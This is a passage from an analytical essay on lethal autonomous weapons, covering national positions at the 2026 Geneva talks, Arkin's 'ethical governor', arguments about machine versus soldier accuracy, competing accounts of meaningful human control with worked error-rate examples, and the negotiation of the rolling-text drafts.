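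This reservation weakens the claim that existing law is enough, because existing law is not the same for every state. The ICRC regards the main rules on attacks as binding on all, while Turkey reserves the right to disagree about some of the duties in the text. Commanders' obligations could therefore depend on which army they serve in. A treaty would not remove that difference for states that stayed out, but the states that joined would have agreed to the same duties.

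### India, Israel and the European middle

At the September meeting, India's delegate argued for a new mandate that would give states enough time to keep deliberating and to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. India worries that rules might hold back legitimate research and peaceful uses, and it asked other governments not to stigmatise new technologies. It also said that states live in "different security realities". India does have two nuclear-armed rivals as neighbours, but that affects which rules it could accept more than whether any rules are needed.

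Israel's delegate called the CCW the most appropriate forum, stressed that the agreed text does not settle the nature of any future instrument, and offered to continue the discussion.

The British delegate asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the previous week's consensus, but neither called for a binding instrument nor ruled one out. France would have accepted a mandate to negotiate, but recognised that others disagreed and said it would work towards whatever could win consensus. Germany regretted some omissions from the text and looked forward to discussing the next mandate. Unlike Russia and Turkey, none of the three opposed negotiations in these statements. But they were less insistent than Austria and Ireland, which said that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would be a mistake.

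### China's two categories

China's position is hard to classify because it has supported a prohibition in principle while defining the prohibited weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the Group, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to go beyond what people expected. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people keep control of it, can suspend it at any time, and can use it in line with IHL.

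If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the prohibition would cover almost no weapon that an army might want. Weapons that kill indiscriminately are already unlawful, and few commanders would buy one they could not switch off. Many of the disputed weapons also fit neither category. For example, a drone that attacks only tanks does not kill indiscriminately, so it would not count as unacceptable. But if the enemy has jammed its radio, nobody can recall it, so it would not meet the other category's requirement that people be able to suspend it at any time.

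At the September meeting, China supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and asked for a next mandate that all parties could accept. Hiebert calls its position strategically ambiguous and cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. The study found that the armed forces were building prototypes of AI that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The requests don't show that China already has the systems it wants, and the United States has similar ambitions. But they suggest that Beijing expects a wide range of weapons to count as "acceptable".

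In November 2024, Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has much to lose by this, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Both would have more to lose by accepting the same limit on autonomous drones, which they expect to be useful.

### Flexibility, rivals and guidance before law

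The most practical American argument is that no single amount of human involvement suits every weapon. The Lieber Institute contrasts a system that defends against incoming drones with a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) used in a complex city. The defensive system may need much less human input in real time. A rule strict enough for the loitering munition could leave soldiers unable to defend themselves against a swarm of drones.

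This is a good objection to a rule that requires a person to approve every shot, but it is much weaker against most of the rules governments have discussed. The ICRC's proposed limits vary with the target and the surroundings, and the phrase "context-appropriate" already allows for different contexts. American diplomats respond that states would interpret such a phrase differently, but the same could be said of "appropriate levels of human judgment". They could answer that senior reviewers settle what the phrase means within one department, whereas under a treaty 100 governments would each have a view. That answer is sound for American weapons, though it gives civilians in other countries no protection against anyone else's.

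One argument against fixed standards is that they would handicap armies that obey them against enemies that do not. Trump's June memorandum accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and American officials have long said that they may be compelled to build lethal autonomous weapons if rivals do. The danger is real for a country that expects to fight Russia or China. Yet the United States accepts that IHL, including the rule of distinction, binds it even when an enemy breaks the law.

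The argument about rivals therefore counts only against treaty limits that go beyond what IHL already requires, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. Its strength depends on how much human control IHL already implies. The ICRC thinks IHL implies a good deal. American officials say it requires judgement in applying distinction, proportionality and precautions, but sets no separate standard of control. In a working paper published by the United Nations (2019), they called existing law a "comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons and described internal testing and legal reviews as essential to applying it.

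Other governments argue mainly about timing. Singapore's delegate said in September that many people would regard a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that a "premature" one would fall short of it. The delegate added that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons. South Korea also wanted all the major states involved. The United States proposed several more years of work, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies IHL. Such exchanges could help, because officers who have tested these weapons know things that diplomats do not, and a government may describe its practice more candidly if the description is not about to become an obligation.

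Norway's delegate replied that governments can settle the open questions during negotiations, and that a mandate to negotiate could cover practical guidelines as well as binding rules, so that guidance and law would develop together. The ICRC noted that the agreed text mostly recalled general principles and lacked the operational guidance that developers and users need, and called this "a missed opportunity". Twelve years of talks in Geneva have produced little such guidance, which weakens the case for waiting if guidance is supposed to come before law.

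Voluntary commitments have had mixed success elsewhere. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. But at the third international summit on the subject, in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the final document, according to Hiebert. The United States, Russia, China and Israel declined, although the document was not a treaty. A government may have good reasons to reject a particular text, but these refusals make it harder to believe that the four states see guidance as a step towards law. Turkey has said explicitly that it does not see guidance that way.

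## The case for letting machines decide where they perform better

Governments that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly argue about who should set the limits. Some engineers, lawyers and philosophers go further and argue that a machine should make the targeting decision wherever it would kill fewer people unlawfully than soldiers would. If they are right, a rule that always requires a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths.

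### Soldiers under fire

The best-known version of this argument is Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expects machines to behave better in battle than soldiers, who sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. He does not expect the machines to behave perfectly.

Much of the argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding up has a second or two to decide whether it carries a bomb, and may die if the guess is wrong. A robot could wait, because if nobody is nearby, the most the army can lose is the robot. Its commander can therefore set it to fire only when its identification of the target is almost certain.

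Arkin adds that a robot would not become angry when the enemy kills a comrade, and that it could carry sensors that see through walls. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, thinking it was diving to attack them. Schmitt (2013) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* that the ship's computers correctly showed it was climbing. Even with that data, a machine acting alone would still have had to work out that the aircraft was an airliner.

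The self-preservation argument is much stronger for robots that replace infantry than for drones. The crew of a remotely piloted drone is already safe, often on another continent, so making the drone autonomous does not remove any fear of death. Arkin worries instead that distance can numb these crews to killing. He also suggests that robots could watch the soldiers around them and report crimes, which might deter some. This is a good idea, but unarmed robots could do it too.

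### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin relies heavily for evidence about soldiers on a survey of American troops in Iraq by the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The survey team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006 and held focus groups (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). It was the first survey in the series to ask about ethics. Officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units most exposed to combat, so the results do not describe American troops in general.

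About 10% of respondents said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. By Arkin's figures, 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), another account of the same survey, gives 44% as the share of soldiers who would report such a comrade, while Arkin's figure implies 55%.

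These numbers are disturbing, but most of them measure attitudes. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating people. The acts they admitted were not targeting decisions, and an autonomous weapon would not replace the soldier who kicks someone during a house search. The finding that most supports Arkin is that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians, because anger could plausibly affect decisions to shoot as well.

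Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam in which every man in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. This study is more relevant, though its figures combine men who only witnessed atrocities with those who took part in murder.

Soldiers can also improve. Warner and colleagues tested a training session of 60 to 90 minutes in one brigade in Iraq, in which unit leaders showed clips from war films and discussed them with their troops. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers reported damaging property unnecessarily. Three months afterwards, 5.0% of 421 did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and some soldiers may simply have learned which answers their leaders wanted. Even so,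 comparisons of future machines with the soldiers of 2006 should allow for improvement in soldiers too.

Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians in war includes revenge and recklessness, but also punishing a population and removing people who might fight later. Governments and commanders can adopt the last two as policies, so some of the killing that worries him does not start with frightened soldiers. Schmitt answers campaigners who praise human compassion by pointing to Rwanda and the Balkans, where emotions led to horrendous suffering. But leaders organised much of that killing, and autonomous weapons would have carried out their orders without anyone having to be persuaded.

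Soldiers also hold back from firing. Arkin repeats a wartime finding that only 15% of about 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have disputed the figure. If it is even roughly right, machines would take many lawful shots that soldiers have passed up.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of software that would keep an armed robot within the law. Arkin calls it an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It works in five steps:

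1. Another part of the robot's software proposes an attack, and the governor intercepts the command before it reaches the weapon.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is a convoy" or "the target is near a hospital". Each identification comes with a degree of certainty, which must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and stay the same on every mission, while others come from the current rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
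4. It looks for a positive instruction, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot does not fire.
5. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least damage. If that is still more than the target's importance justifies, it tries a less effective weapon, and if none will do, it holds fire.

For the last step, the prototype uses a scale of military importance from one to five. At level one the robot may attack only if it predicts no collateral damage, at level two it may cause a little, and at level five it may cause a lot. When the governor blocks an attack, it shows the operator which rule was the reason, so investigators would have a record they rarely get from a soldier.

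The laboratory ran the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

In the taxi case, the moral judgement was made beforehand. Somebody decided that a convoy of that importance was worth a few civilian deaths, and the software applied that decision to people whom nobody had considered individually. The programmers made up the values for the simulation, but a real army would have to choose its own, and a ruthless army could choose badly.

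The governor also depends on correct identification. Its designers treated this as a major assumption, and the simulation gave the drone pre-identified targets. If the sensors mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, the governor may restrict how the bus is attacked without preventing the attack. Arkin lists telling combatants from civilians among several remaining "daunting problems" and says it is too early to know whether the project will succeed.

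### When accuracy could become a duty

Some lawyers think existing law may already favour the more accurate machine. Sassòli (2014), drawing in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* on experience of wars in which people committed many violations, finds it more reasonable to expect compliance with the law from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier in danger. A robot can also delay using force until it has established that the target is legitimate.

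Schmitt, who taught at the US Naval War College, was responding to Human Rights Watch's call to ban autonomous weapons. He argues that IHL requires reasonableness, not perfection, from both people and machines. If a reasonable attacker would hesitate over whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must not fire. Programmers could approximate this, for example by raising the weapon's threshold for firing when its sensors detect a child. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise argues that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

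On proportionality, Schmitt suggests that people set a low ceiling on civilian harm for each type of target and let the weapon adjust it, for example by raising it for a tank in a large group. In 2013 he doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage robustly. Software has since become far better at discussing such questions, but assessing military advantage also requires current information about the commander's plans, which may not reach a drone whose radio is jammed.

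Schmitt's most important argument concerns the rule on precautions, which requires attackers to choose the feasible means that will cause the least civilian harm without giving up military advantage. He concludes that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if an equally effective weapon under human control would harm fewer civilians without seriously endangering its operator. The same rule should sometimes require a commander to use an autonomous weapon, although Schmitt does not say so explicitly. Suppose a commander can destroy the rocket launcher beside the house with either of two drones. The remotely piloted drone would probably kill all four people inside, while the autonomous one would probably kill one, because it can time its strike better. If both are ready and equally likely to succeed, the commander seems to have a legal duty to use the autonomous drone.

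That duty binds only a commander who has the weapon and good grounds for expecting less harm from it, and it does not require governments to buy one. The commander must also still judge the attack lawful, which is possible here because the commander knows about the launcher, the house and the four people. If a drone searches a district for six hours and the commander knows none of these things, the ICRC would say that greater accuracy does not make up for the missing judgement.

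In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Anderson and Waxman discuss weapons that do not exist yet. They warn of a less visible risk of a ban, which is that governments might never develop automation that makes force more precise. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they call it "morally wrong not to seek such gains as can be had". This argument supports doing research, and not banning weapons before anyone knows what they can do, more strongly than it supports fielding them. Anderson and Waxman themselves expect somebody to sell a weapon that attacks anyone who is shooting and ignores nearby civilians, because it is much easier to build than a lawful one.

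The philosopher Erich Riesen, who summarised his case on the Blog of the APA, argues that autonomy could also benefit the soldiers who do the killing. Remote control protects them from death, but they may still suffer psychologically and morally from what they do, and autonomy could spare them that as well. Heyns feared exactly this, because he wanted somebody to feel the weight of each death. Riesen also hopes that robots, which can take more risks than soldiers, would make non-lethal weapons practical and so save enemy soldiers.

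All these arguments depend on the machine performing better, and they do not answer objections to delegation that would hold even if it did.

### Better than whom?

Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, proposes that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the state can show that the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers. Heller thinks machines may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a city. Anderson and Waxman similarly expect the first uses to be against other machines, or in places with few civilians.

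Comparing a machine's performance with that of soldiers is a sensible test, but it leaves open which soldiers to use. A machine that outperforms a frightened 20-year-old at a checkpoint may still do worse than a drone crew with a lawyer, live video and an hour to think. The fairest comparison is usually with a person who has the same sensors and software, because an army that can build the autonomous weapon can also show its output to an officer. The officer may review that output badly, so a trial would have to measure how the officer and the machine perform together.

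The examiners also need to know who the targets really were. They know this on a test range, where they placed the targets themselves, but often not in war, because the people killed can't explain what they were doing and the attackers may record them as fighters. If engineers train and test a weapon on an army's past decisions, a high score shows that the weapon reproduces those decisions, including the mistakes. If examiners counted only wrongful attacks, a weapon that never fired would rank first, so they must also count missed targets.

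The legal scholar Marta Bo objects that nobody can compare machine and human targeting errors because statistics on the human ones are lacking. Heller calls this a legitimate concern, but points to psychological experiments, figures on how accurately soldiers shoot, and records of misidentification in Iraq and Afghanistan. This evidence shows that people make many mistakes, but it does not give an error rate for the task a particular weapon would take over.

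The works that defend the machines offer even less public evidence about them. Arkin's laboratory offers a simulation, and Heller (2025) offers a forecast, conceding that machines may not yet be better than people at recognising and classifying objects. Neither reports a trial in which an autonomous weapon and soldiers attempted the same task under combat conditions. Outsiders can hardly check American test results either, because officials do not say whether such weapons exist. Any figures that armies or manufacturers publish need careful reading, because a drone that reaches 80% of the objects it is aimed at may still be aimed at the wrong ones.

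### From trials to the battlefield

A weapon can do well in a trial and badly in use, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose testers show it equal numbers of launchers and timber lorries, and it classifies 95% of each correctly. Of every 100 vehicles it attacks in the trial, 95 are launchers. If the army then sends it over a district with 10 launchers and 990 lorries, it will attack nine or ten launchers and about 50 lorries, so about five out of six vehicles it attacks will be civilian. The wider the area a weapon searches, the more civilian objects it has to classify correctly.

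An enemy will deliberately make this worse. Once launcher crews learn what the weapon looks for, they can cover their vehicles with timber, build decoys, or park where the weapon will not fire. Some of these tricks only protect the crews, but disguising launchers as lorries endangers every lorry driver if the army responds by widening the target profile. Drones running the same program also share its weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool them all.

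Heller replies that no army can train soldiers for every situation either. Machines can practise far more often, and no exercise can give soldiers a realistic fear of death. Both points are fair, but an officer can warn soldiers about a new trick in a sentence, whereas engineers may have to collect new examples, retrain the weapon and test it again. They can then send the correction to every drone at once, which no army can do with people. Whether this favours soldiers or machines probably depends on how quickly the enemy changes its methods. Sassòli thinks that lawyers and armies must agree on parameters for comparing machines with people. Those parameters would have to include how both perform after the enemy adapts.

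### Fewer errors per attack, more attacks

Greater accuracy might not save lives if it comes with more attacks. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks a month and hit the wrong target in 10 of them. An autonomous weapon cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, but it is cheap and can operate around the clock, so the army now makes 300 attacks a month and hits the wrong target in 15. If each mistake kills as many civilians as before, civilian deaths from mistakes rise by half. Even at 200 attacks a month, there would be as many mistakes as before.

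A defender of the weapon can point out that it also hits 285 correct targets a month, while the soldiers hit 90. If the army had to destroy all 285 anyway, soldiers would have needed about 317 attacks and made about 32 mistakes, more than twice as many as the weapon. Its effect on the total number of mistakes therefore depends on whether the army would eventually have made the extra attacks without it. Some will surely be new, because the army may use a cheap drone against a junior fighter it would not have sent a pilot to attack.

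IHL does little to settle this. Commanders weigh proportionality for each attack or bounded operation, and every one of the 300 attacks might be lawful when they launch it. No rule limits how many civilians an army may kill by honest mistake over a month. A government that wants to show that its machines spare civilians would therefore have to publish how many attacks they make and against whom, as well as their error rate.

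## What human control has to consist of, and what states agreed in 2026

A commander who knows an autonomous weapon's error rate still has to decide where to send it, for how long and against what. Defenders of human control disagree about whether these choices, made before launch, can be enough. For example, a commander might give the drone that hunts for the rocket launcher six hours to search 100 square kilometres around the small town. The drone carries several missiles and attacks any vehicle that matches its target profile, without human approval. The commander has a map and the previous day's images. An operator can watch the drone's video and abort a strike while the radio link works.

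### Four accounts of control

Article 36, the campaign group behind the phrase "meaningful human control", set out three conditions for it in 2013. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information, including why a machine has proposed a particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who plan and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group wanted people to have this control over each individual attack.

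The drone strike was probably not under meaningful human control. The commander launched the drone but took no action to start its strike on a particular vehicle two hours later, and possibly nobody knew at that moment why the drone had picked that vehicle. Even if the whole flight counts as one attack, which the commander did start, the commander still lacked the necessary information about the vehicle.

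In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who later presented the 2023 American directive to reporters, started from weapons already in use. Some homing missiles cannot be recalled after launch, but few people think that whoever fires one has lost control of the attack. Scharre and Horowitz asked that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the action is lawful. They also asked for design, testing and training good enough to make the operators' control effective.

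On this account, the decision can come at launch. Using a weapon for twenty minutes over a bare ridge would meet the conditions. Using it for six hours around an inhabited town would probably fail them because the commander knows too little about the town, not because nobody approved the strike. The testing condition also means that part of the control takes place on a test range, perhaps years before the attack. A commander cannot make up for inadequate testing by watching the screen more closely.

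Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers in Delft, asked what it could mean to control a machine that nobody is operating at the time. They borrowed from a theory of moral responsibility on which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) they turned this into two conditions:

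- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** for whatever the system does, there must be at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

One can test for tracking by changing a fact that would matter to the commander and seeing whether the drone behaves differently. If a bus pulls up beside the launcher, the commander would want to hold fire. A drone that detects the bus and holds fire is tracking that reason, even with no radio link, while a drone that searches only for launchers is not. On this view better software can increase human control. Defenders of autonomous weapons would welcome that result, but it is an odd one for Article 36.

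But tracking is a demanding condition. The commander would also hold fire if a ceasefire had begun ten minutes ago, if the launcher had run out of rockets, or if its crew were trying to surrender. Nobody can list all such reasons in advance, so no trial could certify that a drone tracks them. It also matters whose reasons the drone tracks. The two philosophers specify moral reasons because a drone that faithfully carried out a ruthless commander's wishes would be under somebody's control, but not the kind they want.

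Tracing can fail even when everybody involved is competent. For example, an engineer may know that the drone confuses launchers with loaded timber lorries in low sun, but has never heard of this town. The commander knows about the town's timber yard but not about the drone's problem in low sun, so neither of them can foresee the mistake. This failure, at least, is easy to fix, because somebody can tell the commander about the problem.

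The scheme closest to a set of instructions came from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, sorts measures of control by what they act on. Some limit the weapon, by restricting its types of target, area and duration of use, and by requiring that it can shut itself down. Some control the surroundings, by keeping the weapon and civilians apart, for example with barriers and warnings. The rest let people supervise the weapon and step in. The ICRC had earlier gathered specialists to discuss existing systems, including computerised defences against rockets and mortar shells, and recorded the meeting in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016).

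A commander using the scheme as a checklist might shorten the drone's flight, move it away from the town, wait until police had closed the road, and keep an operator watching the video. The measures can partly substitute for one another. If the enemy may jam the link, tighter limits on area and time have to make up for the possible loss of supervision. The scheme does not define when the limits are tight enough.

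The four accounts differ on strikes by a drone that has lost contact above an empty ridge. Article 36's conditions would probably rule them out, while Horowitz and Scharre could accept them, and the SIPRI and Red Cross scheme could allow them if the limits were narrow. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the answer would depend on what the drone does when a shepherd appears. Pressing a button to approve a strike is not enough under any of the four accounts. An officer who approves a name from software every 45 seconds takes a positive action each time but has hardly any of the information that all four require in some form.

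### What limits on area, time, targets and attacks do

Suppose the 100 square kilometres hold 200 objects that look something like a launcher, all of them civilian lorries and buses. On one pass, the drone has a 0.5% chance of mistaking each one for its target. The commander should then expect an average of 200 × 0.005 = 1 wrongful attack per pass. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

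If the vehicles are evenly spread, cutting the area to a quarter leaves 50 of them and an expected 0.25 wrongful attacks. The chance of at least one wrongful attack falls to about 22%. If they are unevenly spread, the risk depends on which quarter the commander picks. Twenty-five square kilometres of hill tracks might hold 10 vehicles, which gives an expected 0.05 wrongful attacks. The quarter with the town and the timber yard might hold 150, which gives 0.75.

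Shrinking the area helps less than it seems to if the commander does not also shorten the flight. A drone that needs an hour to cover the whole area can cover a quarter of it in 15 minutes, so in a full hour it looks at each vehicle there four times. If each look carries an independent 0.5% chance of error, the expected number of wrongful attacks is about one, the same as for an hour over the whole area. Six hours over the whole area would produce about six. If errors instead come from permanent features, such as the shape of a lorry's body, the drone makes them on the first pass, and further passes add none. Real errors are presumably a mixture of both kinds. A shorter flight also leaves less time for other vehicles to enter the area and for the commander's information to go out of date.

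The commander could also narrow the target profile, for example by requiring raised launch rails. If that lowers the chance of misreading a vehicle from 0.5% to 0.1%, a single pass over 50 vehicles would produce an average of 0.05 wrongful attacks, or one in every 20 such missions. However, the drone would not attack a launcher driving with its rails down.

If the drone is limited to one attack, the chance of a wrongful attack on a pass over the original area can still be as high as 63%, but the chance of two or more falls from 26% to zero. Such a limit is most useful when someone has underestimated the error rate. If dust raises the rate from 0.5% to 10%, the drone will mistake about 20 civilian vehicles for launchers in one pass, and without a limit it would keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

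These calculations cover only mistaken identity, not the harm from striking a real launcher beside a full school. IHL also sets no acceptable figure, so a commander who reaches 0.05 has taken more care than one who accepts six, but has not necessarily acted lawfully. Every number here depends on the 0.5% rate, which someone must have established by testing the weapon in similar conditions. If the true rate is 10%, one pass over the quarter-sized area yields five wrongful attacks instead of 0.25.

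### Other names for it

Diplomats had mostly stopped saying "meaningful" by 2026. The UN disarmament office's page for that year's Geneva sessions lists a side event whose title included 'the Retreat from "Meaningful"' (UNODA, 2026). Critics of the word have long had a point, since people can call almost any control meaningful, but the alternatives proposed in 2025 and 2026 tend to shift the difficulty rather than remove it.

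"Embedded human judgment" suggests the judgement that people build into a weapon and its orders before anyone activates it. In the drone's case, that means the profile, the perimeter and the time limit. These matter, but every weapon embeds somebody's judgement, even a badly made weapon. "Mindful human control" suggests an alert person at the controls. That would rule out the officer who clicks through a list half asleep, but even an alert operator can't control a weapon when the link is jammed.

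"Meaningful human command" moves attention from the operator to whoever gives the order. The Australian researcher Kate Devitt developed the idea in 2023 by comparison with advance care directives, in which patients decide while they are well what doctors may do later. A commander would likewise decide in advance, slowly and on the record, what an autonomous weapon may do when the commander can't be consulted. This describes the drone's launch better than the image of a hand on a joystick does. But a commander's instructions, like a patient's directive, may not cover the situation that arises.

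### The drafts of December 2025 and July 2026

Governments were meanwhile drafting their own wording in the Group of Governmental Experts. The group had called in 2023 for limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). From 2024 it worked from a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks.

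The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes close to the SIPRI and Red Cross scheme. It provides that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. States should ensure this through several measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people give due regard to ethical considerations;
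- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning as it goes;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

For the drone, this would mean nearly all the limits in the worked example. However, the wording on control is weak. Control is "needed" and states "should" ensure it, whereas the draft flatly prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Earlier versions went further. In a briefing on the early 2025 draft, Article 36 (2025) welcomed rules that combined a duty to exercise control with a prohibition tied to it. By December the prohibition had been removed, so a state that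 used a weapon without adequate human control would have gone against only a recommendation, unless it also broke another rule.

The December draft also did not require the weapon to be predictable or reliable, so it gave no assurance about the 0.5%. The draft that the Chair circulated on 7 July 2026 included such a requirement. According to the ICRC, its paragraph 39(c) covered predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and required the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

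The July draft also dropped the limit on targets, which the ICRC criticised. The December wording, "military objects", was already looser than the limit the ICRC wants, because it arguably covers a bus while soldiers are aboard.

### The order of three words

In August the Chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Delegates spent much of 1 September discussing the change, according to the machine-made transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel supported it, arguing that the old order could lead people to imagine continuous human control over a weapon in operation, when people may exercise their judgement through the design, the mission plan and the decision to activate. Britain agreed and added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force needs. Portugal had insisted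 that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

The Greek delegate's point makes the change smaller than it looks. If a later clause specifies who exercises the control, the adjective has only moved. Still, the new wording makes it easier for a government to count a geofence or a timer as "control".

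The question of when a person must be able to act mattered much more. Under the Chair's wording, people would determine from the anticipated effects that the use of a weapon would comply with the law, and they could exercise control directly or indirectly. New Zealand worried that the requirement to comply would cover only the determination and not the action itself. One proposed addition would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that a defence against incoming missiles leaves only seconds, too little time for a person to intervene usefully, and that the addition seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy.

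That addition would have required the drone's commander to have a working link for all six hours, whereas a sound assessment before launch could otherwise be enough. The ICRC's delegate took a position between the two. The delegate said that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A commander can do that without a link only if the area is small enough and the time short enough.

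Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were obligatory. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" and "inter alia" risked making essential safeguards optional. Egypt and the ICRC agreed that the measures should not be treated as optional. Canada, however, did not regard them as existing obligations or think that a state had to apply them all together. The ICRC pointed out that the measures required little in any case, because they set no maximum area or time.

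The Chair's suggestions had dropped the number of engagements from the list of limits, on the view that the scale of an operation already covered it. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted it restored. The arithmetic favours their position, because limits on area and time work by restricting how many vehicles the drone looks at, and so rely on the estimated error rate, whereas a cap on attacks still holds if that estimate turns out to be wrong.

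### Predictability and reliability

Delegates discussed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability the next day, according to another United Nations transcript. Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest defence of these terms. Under the text, people were to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether it would comply with the law. They can do this only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave (predictability) and if it behaves that way consistently (reliability). Traceability and explainability matter afterwards, when investigators have to establish what happened and who should answer for it.

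Four delegations objected, for different reasons. Russia said the concepts were unclear and would not accept them undefined, but offered to help define them. The United Arab Emirates accepted an appropriate level of predictability and reliability as a goal, but pointed to the lack of agreed definitions. Turkey objected to the Chair's removal in August of the word "adequately". Its delegate said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that a literal reader could take the new sentence as requiring a guarantee that nobody can give.

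Turkey was right about that sentence, and the Chair had probably made the requirement easier to attack by tightening it. According to a United Nations transcript of the same debate, another delegation suggested that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That wording would have addressed Turkey's complaint while keeping the substance of the requirement.

The United States went further. Its delegate said that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, and proposed that states test weapons "to assess the reliability" of their functions. This is a fair description of the treaties, because no article of Additional Protocol I requires a commander to understand a weapon for its own sake. But a commander who does not know how often the drone mistakes lorries for launchers can hardly judge what precautions are feasible or what harm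 to expect. The American wording would have states measure a weapon's error rate, but would not require that rate to be acceptable.

### The last two days

On 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft and explained the changes, according to the United Nations transcript. He had removed a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons. In the December version, states were to refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures. Turkey had asked for the deletion the day before, arguing that a non-binding text should not legislate on procurement and industrial policy. The Chair said that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left the matter to any future negotiations.

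Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines all regretted the loss. It matters because commanders decide how to use the weapons they have, and once a drone that nobody can use lawfully reaches a commander at war, there will be strong pressure to use it anyway.

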